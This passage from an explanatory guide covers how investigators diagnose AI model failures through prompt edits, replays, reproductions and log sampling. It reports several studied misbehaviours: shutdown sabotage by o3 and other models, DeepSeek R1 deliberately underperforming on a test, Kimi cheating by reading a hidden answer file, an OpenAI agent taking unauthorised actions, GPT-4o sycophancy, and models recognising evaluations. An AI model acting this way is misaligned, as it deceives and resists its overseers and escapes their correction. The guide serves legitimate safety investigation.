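| 9.8 kg and 9.11 kg | Units make a date or verse unlikely. If the error disappears, that favours the date and verse account. |
| 9.11 first, 9.8 second | If the answer changes to 9.8, the model may be choosing the second number. |
| "smaller" in place of "bigger" | A model that misjudges the sizes should answer 9.8. If it answers 9.11 again, it may just favour that number. |
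| "Q:" without "A:", and the reverse | The plain and failing formats differ in both places, and this shows which one matters. |

The order of the numbers matters. Yuchi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always chose the second number, whatever the values were. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct can't be choosing by position alone, since it chose 8.7 over 8.12, but a weaker preference for the second number could still decide its answer when it otherwise favors neither number strongly.

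Adding a clarification to the prompt is less informative. TechNode's *Large language models are rubbish at elementary level math* (2024) reports that ChatGPT and Kimi corrected themselves after users added "in terms of numerical value". The phrase might have ruled out reading the numbers as dates or version numbers, or it might only have implied that the first answer was wrong.

Copying attention repaired the answer in Sandoval's main experiment, but it may have transferred a preference for the first number rather than a better comparison, because both runs contained the same two numbers in the same order. An investigator could test this by copying attention from a plain run on 6.2 and 6.35, where the second number is larger. The model should still choose 9.8 if the copied attention restores the comparison, but 9.11 if it only transfers a preference for a position.

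Each of these tests needs many pairs of numbers, but only one run per pair at temperature zero. If the repair worked on all of 50 randomly chosen failing pairs, then by the rule of thumb its success rate on such pairs would be above 94%. Sandoval used 20 times as many runs on a single pair.

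## Which prompt edits are tried, and which causes they reveal

Each test proposed for the 9.11 error changes one thing about the prompt. Testing that way can make two real causes both look irrelevant. Suppose the furniture shop's system prompt contains the line "always give the customer a definite answer", and a customer ends a message with "just tell me how many days". After a failed lookup, either sentence is enough to make the assistant invent a return period. The investigator runs four versions of the conversation 100 times each:

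| "Definite answer" line | "Just tell me" | Runs with an invented policy |
|---|---|---|
| present | present | 90% |
| removed | present | 90% |
| present | removed | 90% |
| removed | removed | 5% |

An investigator who stopped after the third version would rule out both sentences.

In *counterfactual testing*, researchers change one element of the prompt or environment, sample new responses, and compare how often the failure occurs. The method needs no access to the model's internals. But the effect of an edit is the difference between two failure rates, and both depend on everything the investigator left unchanged.

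Testing every combination of suspected causes takes 2⁵ = 32 prompt versions for five causes and 1,024 for ten. A plan that needs fewer versions is to remove each cause separately from the failing prompt, then remove all of them and restore each one separately. For five causes, this takes 12 versions, including the original and the one with all five removed. The removals show which causes are necessary, and the restorations show which are sufficient alone. The plan can still miss a cause that works only alongside another one, if a third cause can produce the failure without them.

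### The funding email

*Model forensics* is the study of why a model took a worrying action, especially whether it knowingly acted against its user's wishes or made a mistake. Aditya Singh, Gerson Kroiz and colleagues (2026) applied it to several invented situations. In one, a model has to improve an email asking investors to fund a company in Myanmar. The company's files include a legal review showing that its main client uses the product for mass surveillance of an ethnic minority.

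Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, added a warning about this to the email in 65% of runs. When the researchers replaced the surveillance with harmless material, it never did. They then edited one suspected reason at a time:

| Edit | Runs with a warning |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Surveillance of people becomes surveillance of vehicles | 35% |
| Remove the sentence saying that the workflow is automated | 51% |
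| State that investors face no risk | 54% |
| State that the operations are lawful | 56% |
| Move the company from Myanmar to Sweden | 59% |
| Several factors together, including the country | about 3% |

Of these single edits, removing the ethical content had the largest effect. Singh and colleagues describe it as roughly three times the effect of any other edit. But removing the automation sentence lowered the rate by 14 points, so the ratio is closer to two.

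The country seemed unimportant at first, with an effect of 6 points that the researchers didn't consider significant. It mattered more after they had removed the ethical and legal concerns and one further cue, a sentence saying that investor materials called the client's work "regional security services" without naming the client. With the ethical and legal concerns already gone, the rates were:

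| | Myanmar | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading description mentioned | 18% | 13% |
| Misleading description not mentioned | 19% | 3% |

This looks like a real case of the two-sentence problem. Removing the description alone shifted the rate by 1 point and changing the country alone shifted it by 5, but doing both lowered it by 15.

Small samples could produce a similar pattern by chance. If each rate came from 100 runs, the 16-point fall from 19% to 3% would be clear, since its 95% margin of error would be about 8 points. But the claim that the country matters *more* without the description depends on all four rates. The effect of the country is 16 points without the description and 5 points with it, and that 11-point difference would have a margin of about 13, so it could be due to chance. The investigator would need about 140 runs of each version to bring the margin down to 11.

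The researchers also changed the email's recipient but kept the company's files the same. The model gave a warning in 88% of runs when the email was for the board, 65% for new investors, 56% for a company considering an acquisition, 29% for a reporter, 23% for a regulator, 16% for an internal newsletter and 11% for landlords. They conclude that the model mainly warns people who could lose money by acting on incomplete information. If the reason for the warnings were purely ethical, the rates should have been more similar, and if it were public accountability, the rate for the reporter should have been high.

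That's plausible, but changing the recipient also changes the email's purpose. A warning about surveillance is relevant to an investment decision but would look odd in a message to a landlord, regardless of who stands to lose money. The board is also the only recipient that can directly end the contract.

When the researchers asked the model why it had warned investors, it chose protecting them over holding the company accountable in all 70 runs. This is weak evidence that it warned them for that reason, because its stated reasons depended on the question. When asked to justify its changes to the email, it mentioned investor protection in 100% of the runs with a warning and ethical concerns in 84%. When asked to rank five motives, it most often put human rights first.

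These results don't divide the 65% into shares for ethics, money and law. The rate is zero without the surveillance and varies from 11% to 88% with it. The surveillance gives the model something to disclose, and the recipient strongly affects whether the model discloses it.

### What else an edit changes

An edit can fail to remove the cause it targets. In another situation that Singh and colleagues studied, DeepSeek R1 deliberately gave wrong answers on an arithmetic test in 60.5% of runs. This looked like self-preservation, because the model had read that if it scored above 50%, the developers would make it unlearn its abilities rather than deploy it. The researchers suspected that it had instead misread the document as a request for a low score. They added a sentence saying that they wanted to measure its maximum ability, but the model still underperformed in 34.9% of runs.

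An investigator who stopped there might have blamed self-preservation for more than half of the original failures. But in its written reasoning, the model noticed the new sentence and still treated the document as the more important guide to what the user wanted, which suggested a different cause. More thorough edits to the prompt and document reduced the rate to 4.2%. One of these edits put the consequences in a changelog under a heading that marked them as removed, although the text made clear that they still applied. This might have made the threat less prominent, so the result doesn't completely rule out self-preservation.

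Other edits add a new cause. Kimi K2 Thinking had to work out a secret number from unreliable hints, and it often cheated by reading the file that contained the number. When the researchers described the task as a casual game instead of a serious assessment, cheating fell from 76.8% to 56.5%. But the model's reasoning also contained more comparisons to a hacking competition, where the goal is to find a hidden file. The serious framing may therefore have raised cheating by more than the 20-point difference.

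The same edit can also have different effects in different situations. A general statement that everything was lawful reduced warnings from 62% to 33% when the company's product helped displace people for building projects. When the product helped find new nicotine users among young adults, statements about the law reduced warnings by at most 9 points, from 75% to 66%. Testing an edit on one failing conversation therefore doesn't reliably show how much the same factor matters in others.

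Singh and colleagues recommend reading the model's reasoning before and after each edit, and trying several edits aimed at the same cause. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a later overview of model forensics, gives similar advice and adds that a failed prediction is often better evidence of a badly designed experiment than of a false hypothesis.

In the refund case, deleting the error message leaves a lookup with no result, which the model could treat as another kind of failure. Replacing the error with the correct policy removes the lookup failure but also supplies the answer. Neither edit isolates the effect of the error message, so it would make sense to try both, as well as a message that reports the same failure in different words.

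### The dispute over shutdown resistance

An edit can also stop a behaviour without removing its cause. If the shop adds "never state a policy you haven't looked up" to the system prompt, the assistant may stop inventing policies whether the cause was the "definite answer" line or the customer's demand for a number. This problem is central to a dispute about why some models resist shutdown.

*Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) reports experiments by Palisade Research, a safety organisation, in which a model is partway through a set of maths problems when it receives a notice that its computer will shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of the first 100 runs. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), by the same three researchers, expands the work with more than 100,000 trials on thirteen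 models. Some models interfered with the shutdown in up to 97% of runs despite an explicit instruction not to.

In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda argue that the model has received conflicting instructions, since it can't both finish the problems and allow a shutdown that stops it from finishing. The two groups rely on different versions of the prompt:

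| Version | Palisade's result | Google DeepMind's result |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction to allow shutdown | o3 sabotaged it in 79% of runs | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in 7% |
| Allow shutdown | codex-mini prevented it in 47%, even when told to allow it with the task unfinished | Gemini complied in 84% |
| Shutdown has priority over all other instructions | OpenAI's models resisted less, but often still did | Gemini complied in 100%, and o3 and o4-mini never resisted |
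| Higher stakes | "You will never run again" increased resistance in every model tested | Gemini, told it would be wiped and replaced but that shutdown had priority, complied in 100% |
| Shutdown only after the task | not part of the 2025 post | all three models complied in 100% |

The percentages aren't directly comparable because Palisade counted only successful sabotage, while Google DeepMind counted anything other than immediately requesting the next problem, the step that triggered the shutdown. If a model looked through some files and then complied, only Google DeepMind would count that as a failure.

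Google DeepMind's priority instruction also told the model to keep requesting problems, because Gemini had sometimes stopped making requests as its way of accepting the shutdown. Some of the rise from 84% to 100% may therefore come from clearer directions on how to comply, rather than from resolving the conflict.

No failures in 1,000 runs implies, by the rule of thumb, a failure rate below 0.3% for that exact prompt. But Palisade's most forceful wording also gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction", and it was less effective. Google DeepMind tested Palisade's clarified prompts in its own environment and confirmed that they worked less well than Google DeepMind's. So even 1,000 runs of one prompt may not reliably predict the results of another with nearly the same meaning.

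Both results for higher stakes could be right, even though they seem to conflict. Google DeepMind raised the stakes only in a prompt that already told the model to prioritise shutdown. If that instruction overrides a mild preference for survival, the preference can't affect the result, just as the country had little effect on the funding email while stronger reasons remained. Palisade's increase isn't clear evidence of such a preference either, because its researchers thought the models probably recognised the "never run again" prompt as fiction.

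The prompt that puts shutdown after the task is better evidence against a strong survival drive, because it removes the conflict between finishing the task and allowing shutdown without adding a rule about priorities. A model that wanted to keep running for its own sake should have resisted shutdown there too. Google DeepMind doesn't rule out a weaker preference, but argues that wording affects behavior too much in this environment for anyone to measure one.

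A critic commented below the post that this misses the main concern, because a model that resists shutdown to finish a task has still worked out that staying on is useful, and the same reasoning would apply to almost any task. On this view, an instruction that stops the behaviour shows only that the model currently gives more weight to instructions. One of the researchers answered that resisting shutdown to finish an assigned task differs from a general tendency towards self-preservation, for which the experiment adds little evidence. The two also disagreed about how much safety developers could get by writing the right limits into each prompt.

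Both groups now attribute most of the resistance to the unfinished task, as the title of Palisade's 2026 paper indicates, and both find that wording has a large effect. Palisade Research's *Help keep AI under human control* suggests that current training produces models that "go hard" at tasks. The groups still disagree about how reliably a clear instruction prevents resistance, and about how worrying resistance is when the motive is only to finish a task.

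The number of wordings someone tried before finding one that worked also matters. A commenter on Palisade's 2025 post rewrote the instructions to resemble the scoring rules that models meet in training, with points for allowing the shutdown. This left one case of resistance in 400 runs across four model settings. The commenter warned readers that two of those settings had been used to revise the prompt, so o3's result of 0 in 100 is cleaner evidence. With a line similar to "you will never run again" added, models resisted in 4 of 400 runs.

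### Thousands of automated edits

In all these cases, people chose the edits. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, introduced a system called CHIVE that leaves the choice to a language model:

1. Sample 30 responses to each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real chatbot conversations.
2. Have an investigator model flag unexpected behaviour and write a yes-or-no question that detects it in a single response.
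3. Have an investigator agent make 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, with 30 new responses for each.
4. Have a separate judge score how well the experiments support the explanation.

In one investigation, Google's Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range for a function that generates random numbers. The code called the function's two inputs "max" and "min", although "max" wasn't the maximum. Renaming them "a" and "b" reduced the number of wrong responses from 26 of 30 to 1 of 30.

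A difference that large is hard to explain by chance, but two batches of 30 responses can easily differ by up to 25 points when the true rate is near 50%. The researchers therefore counted an edit as changing the behaviour if it moved the rate by at least 50 points, and as having no effect if it moved it by 15 or less. They dropped the edits in between.

These thresholds make the answers more reliable but favour failures with one dominant cause. None of the five single edits to the funding email in the table above would count as a cause. The ethical edit, at 30 points, would fall between the thresholds, and the other four would count as having no effect, as would either sentence in the refund example. "No effect" correctly describes the result of an edit, but it doesn't mean that the factor never matters.

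Even when edits are automated, it can be hard to tell what caused a result. For Gemma, another agent tried to repeat each edit from a short description of its purpose, and about 12% of the results didn't reproduce. Of the remaining edits, about 10% had changed more than one thing.

### No gain from reading activations

Karvonen and colleagues then used these results to test interpretability tools. A predictor model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation and estimated the probability that a proposed edit would change the behaviour. It could also make up to five requests to a tool that reads the activations of the model under study. Activation oracles answer questions about activations, natural-language autoencoders describe them in words, and sparse autoencoders list the active features with their labels. The table gives the AUC for 1,294 edits on Gemma, where 0.5 is chance:

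| Predictor | Conversation only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved the predictions, and two made Gemini's clearly worse. The tools also didn't help on a second model, Qwen3-8B, or when the number of tool requests changed.

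The tools did change the predictor's answers. The natural-language autoencoder, for example, changed Opus's answer for 16% of the edits that mattered and 10% of those that didn't, mostly towards "no effect". This made its predictions worse for the edits that mattered and better for the others, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. The causal link was explicit in the natural-language autoencoder's output for only 3 of 479 edits that changed the behaviour. In one case, Gemma chose the Twitch channel "xqc" because that name was the default value in an unrelated tool. The descriptions of Gemma's activations mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that the default didn't matter.

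The researchers caution that predicting an edit's outcome only stands in for harder cases where no clean edit exists, since anyone who can run the model can try the edit. In their summary of the work, Karvonen and colleagues add that most of CHIVE's behaviours are simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in stories. They say more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, may be easier to recognise in activations. Developers also often use these tools to find out what a model believed rather than what an edit would change.

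The test covered only tools that read activations. The researchers excluded activation patching and steering because changing the model's internals comes close to running the experiment itself. The result therefore isn't evidence against patching, and better tools might still be able to extract the causal link from activations. Until some tool does better on this test, Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims based on activation readings as only suggestive.

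The researchers also trained models to predict how prompt edits would change their own behaviour. Two models improved considerably, to about the level of Opus 4.8 reading the same conversations. But a different model trained on the same data predicted the first model's behaviour just as well, so the improvement seems to come from learning how the model usually behaves rather than from special access to its own reasons.

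A tool could still be useful for suggesting edits that nobody had considered. Karvonen and colleagues tested this with four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had helped researchers explain strange behaviour. They described each behaviour without its cause and asked two older Claude models for five guesses. In every case, both models named the published cause among their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. But there were only four cases, and Karvonen and colleagues knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made the causes easier to guess.

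## Reproducing an incident outside the deployment where it happened

Before editing a prompt, an investigator needs one that still fails when they run it themselves. In the refund case, that means getting the assistant to invent a policy again outside the shop's live website. A copy with high environment fidelity (one that closely matches the deployment) can be slow and expensive to build, and parts of the original may no longer exist, so most investigators use something simpler. Each simplification can remove the cause of the failure or add a cause that the customer never encountered.

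### What a simplified copy leaves out

The table uses the refund case, except that the row on length imagines an agent working for several hours.

| Left out or changed | How this can hide the original cause | How this can add a new cause |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions | The line "always give the customer a definite answer" is gone. | Without the shop's name and rules, the model falls back on what shops usually do. |
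| Earlier conversation | The customer had already demanded a number three times. | "Does that apply to lamps too?" no longer refers to anything. |
| Tool state | The policy lookup works again, so there is no error. | A stand-in tool returns an empty page, which the real one never did. |
| Length of the task | An instruction from hours ago now stands just above the request. | A summary of the earlier work omits a permission that the user gave. |
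| Sampling settings | At temperature zero, an unlikely answer never appears. | At a higher temperature than the shop's, rare mistakes become common. |
| Serving system | The request never reaches the faulty server. | Different rounding tips a close decision the other way. |

The last row includes faults like the three infrastructure bugs behind the 2025 complaints about Claude.

The copy should also keep any false statements in the original instructions. In four cybersecurity evaluation incidents that Anthropic reviewed in 2026, Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. An investigator who corrects that statement removes something that may well have affected Claude's behavior. If the investigator keeps the statement but runs the model on a sealed machine, the statement becomes true and the model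 no longer encounters evidence against it. The best copy probably keeps the statement and connects the model to an imitation of the internet, since nobody should repeat such an incident on the real one.

Sampling settings are easy to overlook because changing them looks like good experimental practice. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI agents vary between runs, give the example of a support agent choosing between four next steps. The model gives each step a score *z*, and the temperature *T* determines how the scores become probabilities:

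$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

| Next step | Score | *T* = 0 | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 1 | *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 100% | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate to a person | 1.35 | 0% | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask a question | 1.0 | 0% | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0% | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

Suppose the incident is a wrongly denied request, and the deployed agent, running at a temperature of 1, makes this error about once in 50 runs. If the investigator sets the temperature to zero to get repeatable results, the denial won't appear however often they rerun the prompt.

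Fixing the random seed is a better way to make runs repeatable because it makes the random draws the same each time without changing the original probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal recommend seeded runs for diagnosis but caution that a seed can't keep a database or a web page from changing. A single seed also shows only one possible run, so the investigator still needs to try many seeds.

### Why server load can change an answer at temperature zero

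Even at temperature zero, the same prompt often gives different answers in practice. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from an AI company, traces most of the variation to how busy the server is:

1. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect a sum. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But 4 + 4 is 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.
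2. A server processes requests from several users together in a *batch*. The busier it is, the larger the batch.
3. The fastest way to split up the additions depends on the size of the batch, so the software adds the same numbers in a different order when the server is busier. This slightly changes the token scores.
4. If two tokens are nearly tied, the change can reverse their order. The model then continues from a different text, and the two answers can drift apart.

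The company asked a large Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses had the same first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company used software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. That software was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a speed test on a smaller model.

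A larger batch doesn't necessarily make a different answer more likely. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compared Qwen3-8B's answers to one prompt when it was run alone and in four batches. The answer changed from token 58 onwards in a batch of eight copies, but it matched the original in batches of 32 and 128 copies and in a mixed batch of 128. Because the comparison used only one prompt, it doesn't measure how often batching changes an answer.

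Hardware and batch size can also change a model's output. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran models at temperature zero under 12 combinations of graphics-card type, number of cards and batch size. One small reasoning model's accuracy on a maths competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 settings. The competition has only 30 questions, so 9 points is fewer than three of them. The lengths of the model's answers to a given question also varied, with an average standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which doesn't write long reasoning first, the standard deviations were 2 points and about 120 tokens. Storing numbers with more digits removed nearly all the variation in both models.

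Yuan and colleagues partly blame variation in a model's answers on the unpredictable order in which parallel calculations finish. Thinking Machines disputes this, since the operations a model normally uses to produce an answer don't depend on which calculation finishes first. It argues that a server that received the same set of requests would give the same answers. This doesn't help an investigator much, because they usually can't recreate the other customers' requests from the time of the incident.

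In the refund case, the server's load could have determined whether the customer read "60" or "30". An investigator who reruns the conversation on a quiet machine might get "30" and wrongly suspect that the customer misread the answer. To check whether server load is a plausible explanation, they can compare the scores at the first token where the two answers differ. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that rounding may change which token is chosen when the top two scores are close. In one of Yuan's examples, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% under one setting and trailed it by 46.64% to 46.65% under another. If "30" had a probability of 95%, server load would be a poor explanation.

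### Failures that appear only on long tasks

Some failures depend on hours of earlier work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, it sometimes tried to complete a task by taking actions its users hadn't authorised. OpenAI's existing evaluations had missed these failures. The company paused access, built new evaluations from the incidents, trained the model further, and added a monitor that reviews whole runs instead of single actions.

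Forgetting seems to have contributed to the misbehaviour. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that after training for this ability the model kept to its instructions for longer. If an investigator starts a reproduction just before the unwanted action, with the user's instructions pasted directly above it, the model no longer has to remember them over a long run. It may then behave perfectly because the investigator has accidentally removed a cause of the failure. OpenAI's account doesn't give figures for how much of the misbehaviour came from forgetting, so we can't tell from it how often a shortened reproduction would mislead.

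Before restoring access, the company replayed a small set of the environments in which the model had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low severity. According to a footnote, a replay doesn't always reproduce the original action, because of randomness and because the environment is imperfectly reconstructed.

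This makes an uneventful replay hard to interpret, because either the changes fixed the problem or the replay failed to recreate the conditions for it. An investigator can tell which by also replaying the old version in the same reconstruction. If the old version misbehaves in 12 of 20 replays and the new one in 1 of 20, the fix probably worked. If the old version misbehaves in only 2 of 20, the same result for the new one is very weak evidence of a fix. OpenAI's post doesn't report how often the original actions recurred.

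### A realistic trial that missed a failure

High fidelity doesn't help if nobody measures the failure. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the tests had shown before release:

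- Offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared datasets, generally looked good.
- In small A/B tests, which give some live users the new version and compare their reactions, people seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off.
- None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.

The company based its decision on the numbers and completed the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The company changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

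The A/B test was about as realistic as a test can be, with real people having their own conversations in the live product. But it relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, preferences and usage, and people often like being agreed with, so sycophancy could improve the results. The offline evaluations weren't broad or deep enough to detect sycophancy, so rerunning them after the complaints would have produced the same reassuring results.

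The trial may also have been too small to reveal the worst consequences. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier post about the rollback, puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. If a sycophantic answer led one user in 100,000 to do something dangerous, a trial with 10,000 users would probably include no such case, while the full audience would include about 5,000.

A later reproduction could easily have missed the problem too. By Monday the system prompt had changed, so even the same model in the same product would have behaved differently. A new test account would also lack ChatGPT's memory of a user, which OpenAI found sometimes made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

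Early on, the company attributed the model's sycophancy to the combined effect of several training changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a training signal based on users' ratings. As with the two sentences in the refund prompt, testing each change separately could have missed the combined effect.

### Models that recognise a test

A reproduction can also differ from the deployment by looking like a test. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell a test from real deployment. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) names the possible consequence, which is that the model behaves differently on the same task when it recognises an evaluation than when the situation looks like normal use.

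In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell evaluations from real use. They collected 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether its purpose was to get useful work done or to assess the model. The models' AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models in the study.

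Models rarely say unprompted that they suspect they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, cites tests of Claude Opus 4.6 by the UK AI Security Institute. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, compared with 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. *The Evaluation Differential* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 did so in about 9% of transcripts in one alignment evaluation. Searching a model's written reasoning for words like "test" is therefore a weak check for this suspicion. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) also warns that what a model learned about evaluations in training may make it behave more safely in them even if it never mentions a test.

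Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested, and another in which recognising a test and acting on that recognition varied independently. Li and colleagues measured only recognition, and they asked models about it directly, so they treat their results as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. They also assumed that the models answered honestly, an assumption nobody has tested.

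A copy of the refund conversation might contain signs of a test, such as a customer called "Test User" and order number 12345. The investigator can measure their effect on the failure rate by replacing them with realistic details and running the conversation again. If the rate doesn't change, the model may still have noticed other signs of a test.

Starting from a real logged conversation avoids many such signs, but if the shop has since changed models, the old model will have written the logged replies. One common method removes the end of a real conversation and has the model under study write it again. Li and colleagues tried this with up to nine messages removed. The model that wrote the original conversation still accounted for 8% to 11% of the variation in how much the conversation looked like a test, however many messages they replaced, and this share did not steadily decline as they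 replaced more. The original model version is therefore worth keeping after the shop stops using it.

### Recorded tool outputs or live tools

An investigator who reruns an agent has to decide what happens when it calls a tool. Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, distinguish three kinds of replay:

| Kind of replay | What runs again | What it is good for |
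|---|---|---|
| Narrated | nothing, since the investigator only steps through the log | finding where the run went wrong |
| Mock | the model, with the recorded tool outputs | comparing prompts or models under the same conditions |
| Live | the model and the tools | checking whether a problem still exists |

In the refund case, a live replay would probably show nothing wrong. The shop has repaired its policy lookup, so the assistant would find the 30-day rule and repeat it. Investigators still wouldn't know what the assistant will do the next time the lookup fails. Live tools can also have real effects, such as issuing a refund.

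A mock replay returns the recorded error every time, so the investigator can change the system prompt while the lookup keeps failing. But the assistant may also make a call it didn't make originally, for which there is no recording. Suppose that in 100 replays it invents a policy 40 times, admits that it can't find one 30 times, and tries a second lookup with different search words 30 times. Leaving out the last 30 runs gives a failure rate of 40/70, or 57%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 70%, depending on how many of them would have ended with an invented policy. The investigator could return the same error for the second lookup, which seems reasonable if the policy server was down but much less so if it had rejected the original search words. Reporting these runs separately is safest.

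Either kind of replay needs good records. Hydari and Iqbal recommend logging the full text the model received, its output, each tool call and result, and any retries or blocked actions. Vispute and Kadam propose recording tool calls independently of the agent, because an agent's own account can be wrong. In their example, an agent reported searching one region when its request had named another. Their system is a proposal that has had only preliminary use, and they haven't yet tested how well its replays work.

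Outside investigators may not have such records. According to The Decoder in August 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argued that these investigators need to be able to run every model involved in an incident, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, and see complete transcripts or environments.

### Simplifying one step at a time

Despite these risks, simplifying the incident has advantages. If one run of a long task takes three hours, 200 runs take 600 hours of computing, while 200 runs of a short prompt can take minutes. A short prompt is also easier to control. Activation patching works best with two prompts that differ in one respect, and such a pair is hard to make from a log of several hundred pages. If a short version still fails for the same reason, the investigator also learns that nothing they removed was necessary for the failure.

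The risk comes mainly from starting with the short version, because the investigator then has to guess which parts matter. It is safer to start with the fullest copy available and test each simplification:

1. Rebuild the original conditions as completely as the records allow, and run the copy often enough to estimate its failure rate.
2. Remove or simplify one element, run the copy again, and record the new rate.
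3. If neither the rate nor the kind of failure has changed, leave the element out. Otherwise put it back, and note that it matters.
4. Repeat until nothing else can go, then use the small version for prompt edits and patching.

Here are invented results for the refund case, with 200 runs of each version:

| Version | Invented a policy | Said "60 days" |
|---|---|---|
| Full copy | 62 (31%) | 58 |
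| One request at a time instead of batches | 60 (30%) | 57 |
| Also replace the live tool with the recorded error | 64 (32%) | 60 |
| Also remove the earlier messages | 34 (17%) | 31 |
| Restore the messages, shorten the system prompt | 10 (5%) | 9 |
| Customer's last question alone | 70 (35%) | 6 |

With 200 runs per version, a difference between two rates near 30% has a 95% margin of error of about 9 points. The changes to batching and the tool made no detectable difference, so the investigator can keep both changes. The reproduction still needs the earlier messages and the full system prompt.

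In the last row, where the question is pasted into a bare chat window, only 6 of the 70 invented policies gave the 60 days that the customer was told. The failure rate was 35%, close to the real 31%, so someone who started with this prompt might have thought the reproduction nearly perfect. But the bare model usually invents a different number, quite possibly for a different reason, and a circuit traced on that prompt might have nothing to do with the incident.

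The investigator should compare each version with the full copy as well as with the previous version. If five simplifications each lowered the rate by 5 points, each drop would fall within the margin of error, but together they would remove 25 of the original 31 points. As with prompt edits, adding elements back to the smallest version one at a time can also reveal causes that the removals missed.

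Sometimes even the full copy never reproduces the failure. By the rule of thumb used for the 9.11 repair, 200 runs without a failure imply a rate below about 1.5%. The copy may still be accurate, because the original conditions might produce the failure only once in 1,000 runs. The investigator would then need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

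## Drawing incident prompts from production logs

Even a faithful reproduction covers only the conversations someone chose to reproduce. In the refund case, the investigator found 40 conversations by searching the logs for "refund". Starting from complaints or a random sample would have turned up different conversations, possibly with a different cause of failure.

One well-studied conversation can show that a mechanism exists. To estimate what share of the failures it explains, the investigator has to know how conversations got into the sample.

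### What each way of sampling can estimate

| Source of the conversations | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| User complaints | which failures upset people | Customers who believe a false answer don't complain. |
| Cases flagged by a classifier | how often the classifier is right when it flags something | Failures that it can't recognise never appear. |
| Uniform sampling | how common each kind of failure is | Rare failures hardly ever appear. |
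| Stratified sampling | the same, usually with more failures for the same amount of reading | The results are wrong without weights. |
| Matched failures and non-failures | what distinguishes the failing conversations | It gives no failure rate. |
| A search for hard cases | that a failure can happen, and under what conditions | It gives no failure rate either. |

User complaints are a poor guide to how often a problem occurs. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. Across several policies, this share correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. Many people don't report harmful content, and some seek it out.

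In *uniform sampling*, every conversation has the same chance of selection, so the share of failures in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the share in the logs. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) points out that this estimate varies a lot from sample to sample when failures are rare. If one conversation in 400 fails, a sample of 1,000 will contain two or three failures on average.

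*Stratified sampling* divides the logs into groups, such as flagged and unflagged conversations, and draws a random sample from each. The investigator can then read a much larger share of the group where failures are common.

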